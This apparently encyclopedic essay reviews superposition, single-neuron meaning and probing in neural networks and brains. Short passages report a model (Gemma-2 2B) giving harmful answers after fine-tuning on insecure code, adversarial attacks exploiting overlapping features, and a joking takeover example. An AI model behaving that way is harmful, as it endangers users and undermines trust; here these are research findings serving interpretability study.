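The real widths would be some multiple of these, but the table shows how much faster the linear requirement grows. Either way, if the number of features active at once stays the same, the number of possible features grows exponentially with width.

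A sparse readout requires a search, but a network's next layer can apply only one linear step followed by a function such as ReLU. Garg and colleagues proved that, for features that are either on or off, adding this function barely raises the number a layer can hold if the readout must work for every combination of features. Shi and colleagues consider it an open question how much the function helps in general. Working for every combination is also a strict requirement. When overlaps are positive and negative at random, they partly cancel, so the typical interference is closer to √(*k*/*n*) than to *k*/√*n*. A network that only needs to be right on most of its inputs could therefore manage with a much narrower layer than the linear formula requires.

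The direction that best reads a feature can differ from the direction that represents it. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8), so they overlap by 0.6. A probe that takes the dot product of *h* with (1, −0.75) still reads "cat" perfectly, because it gives 1 for the "cat" direction and 0 for the "happy" direction. But an investigator who found this probe by training and added (1, −0.75) to the activations would only partly make the network treat the input as more cat-like, because the probe's direction also avoids "happy".

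### Storing a feature and computing with it

These results concern features already in the layer. A network also has to compute new features from them, such as "mentions a dog and is a question", which takes much more width.

According to Shi and colleagues, Adler and Shavit (2024) compared storing with computing for networks that must output a chosen list of such "and" combinations. Storing the answers takes a width proportional to the logarithm of their number, if only a few are true at once. The lower limit on the width needed to compute them comes from counting the orders in which they could be listed. Suppose one network design must be able to output a million combinations in any order, depending on its weights. There are 1,000,000! possible orders, and specifying one takes about 18.5 million bits. If each weight carried one bit, a single square layer would need about 4,300 units. In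 general, the number of features that a layer of width *n* can compute in this sense grows no faster than about *n*²/log *n*, while the number it can store grows exponentially with *n*. The limit applies to designs that must handle every order, so a network built for one particular list may need fewer units.

Hand-built networks come close to the limit, but it is less clear whether training finds such solutions. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden units to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. The trained network made smaller errors than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had units. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features in the target output, and that the advantage disappeared without the mixing. In a corrected version of the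 set-up, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found that training on squared error produced a network that handled half of the features and ignored the others.

They did get features to share units when they changed the training objective. They raised errors to the fourth power instead of squaring them, which more heavily penalises large errors, such as those from dropping a feature completely. In the resulting network, each feature used five to seven of the 50 units, and each unit was shared by ten to twelve features. When they moved one feature's pattern of activity onto the units of another, the output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. Training can therefore produce networks that share units to compute, though the usual objective did not do so in this task.

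### Mixed responses without superposition

Superposition makes single units respond to several features. In the pentagon, if one feature's direction lines up with a unit, others fall between units. But mixed responses are not always a sign of superposition, because rotating the feature directions relative to the units also produces them.

Suppose a layer has two units, and each responds to one of two features, whose directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each unit now responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features do not interfere and no information is lost. The layer still represents no more features than it has dimensions. An investigator who knew the angle could undo the rotation and find one feature on each axis.

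For this reason Shi and colleagues define superposition by the overlaps between feature directions, which rotation doesn't change, and require that some readout can recover the features. In parts of a network the axes are arbitrary. In an idealised transformer, one could rotate the whole residual stream, turn the weights that read from it to match, and get identical outputs. Units matter more inside a feed-forward block, where a function such as ReLU acts on each one separately. Even there, a unit can end up with several features by accident. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found that random starting weights can put two features on the same unit even when there is room for each to have its own, and that training may then leave them there. Researchers separately dispute what the responses of single units reveal.

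### Whether features are directions

The formula for *h* assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that neural networks represent features as directions. There is good reason to expect this because most of a network's computation is multiplying and adding, so a unit in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction, but would need more steps otherwise.

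There is also evidence that representations add up as the formula requires. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave a vision network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The sum of the activation vectors for the first two pictures was close to the vector for the third. The same held for photographs of a dog and a cat, and the effect was significant over ten further examples. Adding the pixels instead did not produce a match. This is superposition in an older sense, defined by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky in 1990, in which the representation of two things together is the sum of their separate representations. Representations can add up this way even when the features' directions are all at right angles, so the result supports the linear hypothesis but doesn't show that features outnumber dimensions.

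The weak version of the hypothesis, which has strong evidence, holds that networks represent some features as directions. The strong version holds that they represent every feature this way. Days of the week are a possible counterexample. According to Shi and colleagues, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models arrange the days in order around a circle in a two-dimensional plane, and do the same with months. Moving forward a fixed number of days is then a rotation, and Sunday leads back to Monday. The circle needs two dimensions, so it can't be reduced to a larger or smaller value along a single direction. In two larger models, replacing only the activity in this plane with activity from another prompt produced most of the effect of replacing the whole layer's activity. In GPT-2 small, an older model, the circles were just as clear, but the model answered only 8 of 49 questions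 about days correctly, and nobody tested whether it used the circles.

Five separate features squeezed into two dimensions form a pentagon, and an investigator who saw only that ring might mistake it for one circular quantity. Prieto and colleagues (2026) produced a circle much like the one for months by compressing twelve separate but correlated features. The shape alone therefore does not show whether a model has one two-dimensional feature or twelve overlapping one-dimensional features. The evidence for a single feature is stronger when the model uses the curve in a computation. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied a model that represents a count as a position along a curve and manipulates that curve as it counts. A dictionary of single directions, such as the one a sparse autoencoder learns, splits the curve into short pieces without showing that they belong together.

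A different objection is that some of what a network does may not consist of features, straight or curved. In *Styles of Mental Representation*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett criticised the assumption that a system can only use knowledge that it represents explicitly. Suppose a chess player moves a knight by consulting an internal statement of how knights move. Something must then apply that statement to the board. If applying each statement required another, the explanation would never end, so at some point the player must be built to act correctly without consulting one. Dennett called such knowledge tacit. In a network, it would lie in how the weights transform one vector into the next, and no direction need represent it.

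The chess program AlphaZero is a clear example at the level of a whole system. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and it may prefer one move to another because of how thousands of searched positions turned out. The preference appears in its output, but no activation vector contains the reason for it. The example is limited because the search runs outside the network, and it is an open question how much of the computation inside a language model's layers is similar. A defender of the strong hypothesis could reply that every intermediate quantity counts as a feature, even if it means nothing to a human reader, but this makes the hypothesis very hard to test. If the objection is right, a complete list of a network's features would still leave out part of what it knows.

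### How far trained networks use superposition

Nobody has yet shown directly that a layer of a trained language model contains more readable features than it has dimensions. Shi and colleagues found no such count for any trained network in their survey. A count would need a list of features fixed in advance, an error limit, a type of readout, and evidence that more features than dimensions can be read out within that limit at the same time. Researchers choose the features in toy networks, but nobody has such a list for a language model. The size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can't replace the count, because researchers choose that size.

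*Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) used a theoretical result from compressed sensing to estimate that Pythia-410M, a small language model, has room for about 27 features per dimension, given how rarely its features seem to be active. The model may represent far fewer features than it has room for.

The other evidence, which is indirect, comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2023), who studied how small language models recognise compound words in their early layers. Single units responded to the right compound but also to many unrelated phrases, while the summed activations of three units separated one compound from similar word pairs almost perfectly. A code with overlapping features should produce this pattern, though Gurnee and colleagues noted that they had not tried to show that the models represent more features than they have units.

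Yizhou Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model's error changes with its width. If a layer of width *n* packs in many features, the average squared overlap between them is 1/*n*, so error should fall in proportion to 1/*n*. In publicly available language models, error fell as *n* to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1. Their analysis treats each token as a feature and examines only the final step, where the model scores possible next tokens. Other mechanisms could also produce a similar exponent.

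Superposition should also make comparisons between networks misleading. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, proved that if two networks compress the same features in unrelated ways, standard measures of similarity between their activations fall roughly in proportion to the number of units per feature. Two networks with identical features can even score lower than two that share only some features, if the first pair compresses its features more. In pretrained vision and language models, similarity was higher between features extracted with sparse autoencoders than between raw activations. This matches the prediction, but the comparison depends on the autoencoders having extracted the right features.

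An attacker should be able to exploit overlap between features. A small change to an input could slightly activate many features that interfere with the same reading, and their combined effect could cross a threshold that none would cross alone. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to such changes more than tripled as superposition formed. When Stevinson and colleagues (2026) gave a small network as many dimensions as it had classes to recognise, all 1,000 of their attacks failed. For large networks, the evidence linking overlap to vulnerability is only correlational.

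Overlap may also explain why training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour elsewhere, since strengthening one feature also strengthens others that point in similar directions. Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied a set of training examples, some containing insecure code, that made the model Gemma-2 2B give harmful answers to unrelated questions. When they removed the half of the examples whose features lay closest to toxic ones, the number of harmful answers fell from 87 to 57, a larger drop than when they removed the same number of examples at random. Using a language model to judge which examples to remove worked about as well, so the result only modestly supports the overlap explanation.

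Not every network seems to need superposition. Yıldırım (2026) examined one layer of a transformer that forecasts time series and found that expanding its activity into a larger dictionary changed performance by only 0.2% on average and left large parts of the dictionary unused. A forecasting model may have few separate concepts to represent, unlike a language model, which has to deal with almost anything people write about.

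### The prefrontal cortex

Neurons with mixed responses are common in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and holding information in mind. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. It looks like superposition, but superposition fits many features into fewer dimensions, while mixed selectivity is usually explained as spreading a few task variables over more dimensions than they need.

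A neuron that responds to a combination of variables can let a linear readout make distinctions it otherwise couldn't. Suppose two variables are each on or off, and one neuron responds to each. The four combinations lie at the corners of a square. No straight line separates the two corners where the variables match from the two where they differ, so a linear readout can't tell a match from a mismatch. A third neuron that fires only when both variables are on lifts one corner out of the plane, and a flat surface can then separate matches from mismatches. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) enlarged their sample of prefrontal neurons by reusing the recorded data, and estimated that the neurons' activity had as many dimensions as the task allowed. A simulated population in which each neuron responded to a single variable had fewer.

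The mixing causes a problem that resembles interference. In a mathematical model, Orhan and Ma (2015) found that when neurons average their responses to two stimuli, it becomes harder to recover each stimulus separately. Averaging impaired recovery more than halving the strength of the neurons' responses did. But their model differs from superposition of rare features because every variable has a value on every trial, and the readouts do not use the kind of threshold that makes such superposition workable.

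No published study seems to have tested whether prefrontal cortex uses superposition. Researchers would have to show that they can read more features from a population of neurons than its activity has dimensions. The tasks in these experiments involve only a few variables, and electrodes record only a small sample of the neurons in the region.

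## Whether individual neurons have individual meanings

Neuroscientists have mostly recorded from brains one neuron at a time, and the first people to look inside trained networks also studied single units. This approach works best if each neuron has a meaning that a person could state. Rotated feature directions and superposition can both make a neuron respond to several unrelated things, but neither necessarily does, so we can't tell from theory alone how often real neurons have a single meaning. Neuroscientists have argued about this for more than fifty years, and interpretability researchers began disputing it publicly in October 2026.

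### Grandmother cells and concept cells

Around 1969 Jerome Lettvin, a cognitive scientist at MIT, told his students a made-up story about a neurosurgeon who discovered "mother cells", which fired for a person's mother whether she appeared in person, in a photograph, upside down or as a caricature. The surgeon removed all of these cells from the brain of Portnoy, the hero of a Philip Roth novel, which cured him of his obsession with his mother. The surgeon then moved on to "grandmother cells". Neuroscientists adopted that term mainly as a joke and to contrast with distributed codes. Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed something similar two years earlier, calling the cells "gnostic neurons".

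Strictly defined, a grandmother cell would have to fire for the grandmother in any form, fire for nothing else, and be the only cell that fires for her. In Lettvin's story, the surgeon had to remove several thousand cells rather than one.

In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Itzhak Fried and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond to a particular person or thing. They worked with eight epilepsy patients whose surgeons had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, to find the source of their seizures. Each patient first looked at about 90 pictures of people, animals, places and objects. The researchers noted which pictures made a neuron fire, then showed the patient several different views of the same subjects. They made 993 recordings, each from one neuron or a small cluster. In 132 of these, at least one picture produced a response, and in 51 the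 response held across different views of a particular person or thing. One neuron fired for various photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston, though not for photographs of her with Brad Pitt. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name, which looks nothing like the pictures. Researchers now call such neurons concept cells.

The neuron found to respond to Jennifer Aniston must be one of many that do. The medial temporal lobe has roughly a billion neurons, and the electrodes picked up about 50 in a session. If only one neuron responded to her, the chance of recording it in a session would have been about one in 20 million.

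The experiment also doesn't show that the neuron responds only to Aniston. Suppose a neuron fires for 50 of the 10,000 people and things a patient knows. If the researchers show the patient 90 of these at random, the neuron will probably fire for none of them. Of the neurons like this that do fire, about four in five will fire for exactly one of the 90 and look like grandmother cells. These numbers are realistic, since Stephen Waydo and colleagues estimated in 2006 that such neurons respond to about half a per cent of things. The discoverers themselves described the code as sparse.

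The Aniston neuron later turned out to fire for Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, too. In 2015 Matias Ison and colleagues showed how such links might form. Patients learned to associate a person with a place, and some neurons that had fired only for the person began to fire for the place too, sometimes after a single presentation. One could say that such a neuron has two meanings, or one meaning that covers things the patient associates with each other. However, the wider meaning does not seem to include the whole situation. In 2025 Hernan Rey and colleagues reported that such neurons responded to a person in much the same way whichever story the person appeared in.

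Each face cell in a monkey has a precise meaning, but no cell stands for a particular person. Le Chang and Doris Tsao found in 2017 that a cell's firing rate measures how far a face lies along one direction in a space of possible faces. Two faces that look quite different can therefore produce the same response, even though each cell seems to prefer certain faces. About 200 such cells together are enough to locate any face in the space.

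### What mixed neurons add

The strongest case against one meaning per neuron comes from the prefrontal cortex. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed data from monkeys that saw two objects in sequence, chosen from a set of four, and had to remember both through a short delay. In one task, the monkeys judged whether a second sequence matched the first. In the other, they looked at the two objects in the order they had appeared. The twelve possible sequences and two tasks made 24 conditions.

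If every neuron responded to just one of the three variables (the task, the first object or the second object), the population's activity could span at most eight dimensions: one for the overall level of activity, one for the task and three for each object position. Neurons that respond to several variables but only add the separate responses together contribute no further dimensions. For this reason, *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* reserves the term "mixed selectivity" for nonlinear mixing, in which a neuron's response to one variable depends on another. For example, a neuron might fire for a particular object only during the recall task. Such neurons can raise the number of dimensions to 24.

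Rigotti and colleagues estimated the number of dimensions by counting the ways of dividing the 24 conditions into two groups that a linear readout could learn. With all 24 dimensions, a readout can learn all 16.8 million possible divisions. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains that the number of possible classifications grows exponentially with dimensionality, so a readout can learn far fewer divisions when there are fewer dimensions. If the prefrontal population is high-dimensional, a later brain area that can only add up weighted inputs could therefore learn almost any rule about the task without any change in the prefrontal neurons. The estimated dimensionality was near the maximum when the monkeys answered correctly and fell when they made mistakes.

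In another test, Rigotti and colleagues altered the data so that no neuron fired more, on average, in one task than in the other. A linear readout of the whole population could still tell the tasks apart. This is possible because a neuron may fire for one object in the first task and a different object in the second. Such a neuron has no preferred task, but it still helps to distinguish the tasks when a readout combines it with other neurons. Someone who checked each neuron only for a preferred task would wrongly conclude that the population carried no information about the task.

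It is unclear how common this mixing is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal* found only limited nonlinear mixing in two areas of the monkey cortex, with more in the prefrontal area. In a number-comparison task, *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* found some neurons that responded only to a number or only to the decision, and others that responded to various combinations. The mixing also seems to depend on more than random wiring. Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, found that random connections only partly explained the mixing in the monkey data, and got a better match by letting the connections change in a way inspired by Hebb's rule.

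### The neuron for cats and cars

The best-known polysemantic neuron in an artificial network, one that responds to several apparently unrelated properties, is in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described it as "one neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", a description quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. The usual explanation was superposition, in which features share neurons. Cats and cars could share one because few photographs show both close up, so they would rarely interfere.

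On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew this explanation in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi reprints long passages from it. Cammarata had gone back to the familiar grid of cat and car images, spent a few seconds looking for one thing they might all share, and decided that it was a V shape. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, pool-table corners and the fronts of bullet trains also activate the neuron, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for fox faces but not for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

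The pool table and the train are the best evidence for the new label, because nobody would have predicted them from "cats and cars". But Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. That leaves open how much of the response depends on shape alone. If the V were the neuron's whole meaning, a cat's face and a table corner with equally sharp points should activate it equally. One could test this with images that vary the object and the outline separately.

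Cammarata thinks that most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated patterns come from a process he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern, and during training it comes to detect related ones, then patterns related to those. In a language model, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but the last pattern does not contain "iy". Cammarata helped propose both this explanation and superposition, and now believes generalization is mostly the right one.

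Some neurons seem to respond to unrelated things only because the observer doesn't understand the inputs. Cammarata found a neuron in a large language model that fired mostly for "pr", but also for some Bengali text and for web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words in both.

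### Counting neurons with one main job

In many current models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each end of that range, called a pole, can have its own effect. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and between 2% and 4% remain unexplained. A neuron with unrelated meanings at its two poles would count twice towards the 90%, so the share of whole neurons with a single meaning could be a good deal lower.

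Cammarata also returned to GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. Using AI tools to study a random sample of 500 neurons, he judged that about 70% had one main meaning. His 2023 project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in the same model. The main uncertainty in the new estimate is what counts as one meaning, since the sampling error is only about four percentage points either way.

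The two projects used different standards. For OpenAI's 2023 report, a language model wrote a description of each neuron, and a simulation then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. OpenAI scored each description by how closely the predictions matched the real activations. The 1.7% were the neurons with a score above 0.7, which means the description explained roughly half of the variance in activation. The new standard allows offshoots and some unrelated weak activity.

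A description can fit a neuron's strongest responses and still explain little of the variance in its activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 whenever the text mentions tax, which happens at one token in 2,000, and an activation of 1 at another 10% of tokens, for various reasons. Someone who looked only at its strongest responses would conclude that it mainly responds to tax. But the weak activity is so frequent that "mentions tax" accounts for only about 35% of the variance across all tokens. Mowshowitz makes the same general point, that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Whether the weak activity matters depends on whether later layers use it.

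Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and thought several of the examples still looked polysemantic. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and has promised a technical companion paper.

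*NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system in which language models break one neuron's activity into separate conditions and then group similar ones. In one case, the system split a neuron into one group for causes and another for the use of prepositions. Before its refinement step, it found an average of about five groups per neuron in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. This need not contradict the figure of 90%, because the number of meanings depends partly on how finely one divides them, and an auditor might well describe five related groups as one job with offshoots.

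### How to invent a meaning

An ingenious observer can find something in common among almost any set of things, so it is easy to make up a meaning for a neuron after seeing what it responds to. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* imagines a neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships, cigarette-wrapping machines and insulin. These seem unrelated until one notices that Italy makes or grows them all. The essay uses this example to support Cammarata, but Italy produces so many things that a random list of products would often fit the label too.

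People can also invent a single meaning for a real neuron to fit the things it fires for. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two neurons from the image classifier ResNet50. One fired for lipstick and wild boars, and the other for clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Clock faces and combination locks are both round dials with marks around the edge. To include the birds, one might suggest that the neuron detects a long thin shape, such as a clock hand or a neck. That could be right, but so far it is a guess made to fit three examples. It would be better supported if the neuron also fired for compass needles and fishing rods, but not for short-necked birds or dials without hands.

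The label also has to be better than a list of what the neuron responds to. "V shape" is better than "cats, cars, foxes and table corners" if it is simpler and predicts new responses at least as well. The neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself" is a harder case by this standard. The common history explains how one neuron came to respond to both patterns, but someone who knew only the original pattern would not have predicted the last one, so the label still has to mention both. Cammarata would partly reject the question. He now thinks of a neuron less as a noun than as a gate, and finds it more useful to ask what it lets through and keeps out. If "diy" and "do it yourself" have the same effect on the next layers, it makes sense to treat them as one meaning, whatever an observer calls it.

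A neuron's meaning may also be a concept that people have no word for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats only some concepts as understandable to humans. This is reasonable, but it makes it harder to refute the claim that every neuron has one meaning, because a neuron that seems to have several might always represent a single unfamiliar concept. The claim is testable only if someone can say what that concept predicts.

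*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) describes controls for identifying what a neuron responds to. To find neurons that respond to a "for" loop in Python, the method generates programs that contain the loop and comparison programs that use the word "for" in another role, such as inside a comment. It subtracts the neuron's response to the comparison programs from its response to the loop programs to remove the effect of the word itself, then divides the difference by how much the neuron's response normally varies on ordinary code. A score of 2 means that the neuron's response to the loop exceeds its response to the word alone by twice this normal variation.

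Before reading any result, Wilam shuffles the labels on the two sets of programs and also compares two halves of the same set. Neither comparison contains a real difference, so the actual result has to exceed 95% of the results from these comparisons. Even with these checks, the method picked out different neurons when Wilam measured normal variation more coarsely, without separating different kinds of position in a program. The method also starts with a concept and finds neurons that respond to it, so a neuron with a high score for loops can respond just as strongly to something that nobody thought to test.

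### Neurons compared with random directions

A neuron's axis is one direction among many in activation space, and an observer might find a plausible interpretation for any of them. This raises the question of whether single neurons are more meaningful than randomly chosen directions. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this in 12 language models. They gave two models the same sentences, matched each unit in one with the most similar unit in the other, and measured how well the matched pairs agreed on new sentences. They then rotated one model's activations at random and repeated the test. A rotation preserves the distances between activation vectors, so it would not change the score if the original axes were arbitrary.

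The average correlation fell only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, but it fell in all 12 comparisons. The original axes also did better than rotated ones at matching properties such as grammatical correctness and how pleasant a word's meaning is. This advantage was almost absent at the start of training and grew as training went on. But when de Varda and colleagues searched for the best possible rotation, the rotated axes beat the original ones by a wide margin. Most of the structure they were looking for therefore lay along directions that combine many units.

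They studied the residual stream, whereas Cammarata's audits concern neurons in the feed-forward blocks, where there is more reason to expect a network to use single neurons. Even in the residual stream, a favoured axis may have several meanings, since the test shows only that a unit carries more of some property than a random direction would.

De Varda and colleagues also matched the models' units to brain scans of people reading the same sentences. Random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. Each point in such a scan covers many neurons, so these results are not evidence about what single neurons in the brain mean. Meenakshi Khosla and colleagues, whom they cite, had earlier found that the original axes come much closer to the best rotation in vision networks and the sensory areas of the brain. The cat-and-car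 neuron belongs to a vision network, so it may be a poor guide to language models.

Networks can develop neurons that each have a single function in favourable conditions. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) trained small networks on artificial data that fell into clusters, each with its own rule for predicting the answer. Many neurons specialised in one cluster's rule, and a substantial share of these fired mainly for inputs from that cluster. However, most text doesn't have such clear divisions.

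### Meanings in combination

Nanda's other objection is that labels for single neurons do not show what the neurons do together, which would be true even if every neuron had one meaning. In the Hindustan Times's deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires along with a neuron for socks. The general point is old. In the code for a dot's position that Hinton and colleagues described, every unit has a clear meaning, but only the combination gives the position. Similarly, if the V-shape neuron fires for both cats and cars, the network needs other neurons to distinguish them. A code can therefore be fully distributed even though each of its neurons has a simple label.

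Cammarata expects combinations of neurons to become easier to understand as more neurons are labelled, because explaining one neuron limits the possible explanations of the neurons connected to it, as in a crossword. He also reports that larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, gives some support for working directly with neurons. It reports that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and it presents a method for tracing which neurons cause a given output. This tracing can show which combination of neurons a model used for a particular answer, but the same neurons might do something different together on an untested input.

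## Why information that can be decoded may not be used

Researchers can start with a property, such as whether a word is a noun, and look for it in the joint activity of many units, rather than start with one neuron and look for its meaning. They often find the property, in both neural networks and brains. But activity can contain information that doesn't affect what the system does, so finding a property doesn't show that the system uses it.

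### Probes and brain decoding

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a named property from a network's activations. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give the example of a probe for parts of speech, which should output determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun for "The cat meows for dinner". To build it, researchers run many sentences through the network, record the activation vector at each word and pair it with the correct label. They fit the probe to most of these pairs without changing the network's weights. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property learns one weight per unit and a constant, and outputs yes when the weighted sum of the activations plus the constant is above zero. The researchers then test the probe on held-out sentences, because a probe with many adjustable weights can match almost any labels it was fitted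 to.

A probe can pass this test mainly because of what the probe itself has learned. Davies and Khakzar describe an extreme case, in which engineers keep a vision network fixed and train a language model to turn the vision network's activations into captions. One could call the language model a probe, but the quality of the captions depends heavily on what the language model has learned.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this called a control task. Each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "cat" might always be a 3 and "dinner" always a 1. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word. If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech, that is poor evidence about the network if it also scores 95% on the random labels, but much better evidence if it scores only 70% on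 them. Linear probes have less capacity to memorise, which is one reason to prefer them, but they miss properties stored in other forms, like the two opposite features in one dimension that only a rectified readout could separate.

Neuroscientists use almost the same procedure, which they call decoding. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) explains it with a simple experiment. A volunteer looks at stripes tilted one way or the other while a scanner measures blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. The researchers choose a region, such as the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to process most visual signals, and record each viewing as a vector with one entry per voxel. A classifier, usually linear, learns a boundary between the two tilts from part of the data and then labels the rest. The researchers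 repeat this with each part of the data as the test set and compare the average accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing.

### A property that the network ignores

Imagine a network that judges whether film reviews are positive. Its hidden layer has two units. The first has an activation *x*₁ of 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and the second has an activation *x*₂ of 1 for long reviews and −1 for short ones. The output is

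*y* = 3*x*₁ + 0*x*₂

A linear probe with the weights (0, 1) recovers the length of every review perfectly from the second unit alone, including reviews it wasn't trained on. But the network doesn't use the length to compute its output. The second unit's outgoing weight is zero, so setting *x*₂ to zero never changes the output.

A real network may contain information it doesn't use because its random starting weights passed it on. According to Shi and colleagues, Hänni and colleagues (2024) proved that suitable one-layer networks with random weights make every "and" combination of two features readable. The error shrinks roughly as 1/√*n* as the width *n* grows. A probe for "mentions a dog and is a question" could therefore succeed on a network that has learned nothing, so researchers need to compare its score with the score on an untrained network.

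A probe can also mislead about a property that the network does use. If all the long reviews in the data were positive and all the short ones negative, *x*₁ and *x*₂ would always be equal. A probe for positive reviews could then put all its weight on *x*₂ and make no mistakes. The researchers would correctly conclude that the network uses this property, but they would identify the wrong unit.

### The decoder's dictum

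Ritchie and colleagues use the name "decoder's dictum" for the principle that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. In their sense, a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and plays a role in the system because of that information.

They reconstruct the reasoning behind the dictum as follows. If a classifier can distinguish the patterns produced by two stimuli, the patterns carry information about how the stimuli differ. If the brain stores information in patterns of activity, other parts of the brain must be able to read them. A neuron that receives a pattern adds up weighted inputs, much as a linear classifier does. A single neuron could therefore extract whatever a linear classifier can, so the information must be in a form that the brain can use.

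Neuroscientists already reject the inference from "can be decoded" to "is represented" when the classifier is powerful and nonlinear. The output of the retina contains all the visual information that the brain can act on, so a sufficiently powerful classifier could in principle use it to recognise someone's grandmother, yet nobody would conclude that the retina represents grandmothers. Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear classifiers have a milder form of the same fault. They are "informationally greedy", meaning that they exploit any difference between the patterns, whether or not the brain does. Showing that a neuron could read some information also doesn't establish that any neuron does.

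Their best evidence comes from V1, where neuroscientists know a good deal about the code. Neurons that respond most strongly to the same tilt sit together in columns, which are too fine for an ordinary scan to resolve. Classifiers can still decode the tilt from scans, and researchers disagree about why. Individual voxels may happen to contain slightly more columns for one tilt, the tilt that neurons respond to most may vary across V1's map of the visual field, or the classifier may be detecting activity caused by the edges of the striped image. Results for motion are even more puzzling. In one study, a classifier decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5, an area specialised for motion. Most neurons in V5 respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. Ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would therefore wrongly suggest that V1 is the one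 specialised for motion.

Failing to decode information is also not good evidence that it is absent. Julien Dubois and colleagues scanned parts of the macaque brain that respond to faces. In the areas nearest the front, they could not decode from the scans whose face the monkey was seeing, although recordings from single neurons show that these areas strongly represent identity.

Comparing decoding with behaviour gives better evidence. In 2007 Mark Williams and colleagues asked people to distinguish shapes during a scan. The researchers could decode the category of the shape from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital complex, a later area involved in recognising objects. Decoding from the later area worked only on trials that the person got right, which suggests that only the information there guided the answer. Ritchie and colleagues think even this is not enough, because activity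 in one region can correlate with information that the brain uses elsewhere.

They suggest testing whether the arrangement of the patterns predicts behaviour in detail. In experiments by Ritchie, Thomas Carlson and others, people categorised objects faster when the brain's response lay further from the classifier's boundary, as a standard psychological theory of decisions predicts. This test is more demanding, but an unused copy of the right signal would also pass it. In the film-review network, if *x*₂ always equalled *x*₁, distances along *x*₂ would predict the output perfectly. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that such results are not enough to show what the brain represents.

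The dictum is still used. The 2023 paper *Canonical template tracking* introduces decoding as a method that reveals the content of brain representations whenever accuracy is significantly above chance.

### Choice and movement across the mouse brain

The largest test of how widely such signals appear comes from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of European and US laboratories. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from 279 brain areas in 139 mice, made with 699 insertions of fine electrode probes. The published total of 621,733 neurons includes signals that may mix several cells. Strict quality checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons, and the main analyses used 62,857 of these, in 201 regions.

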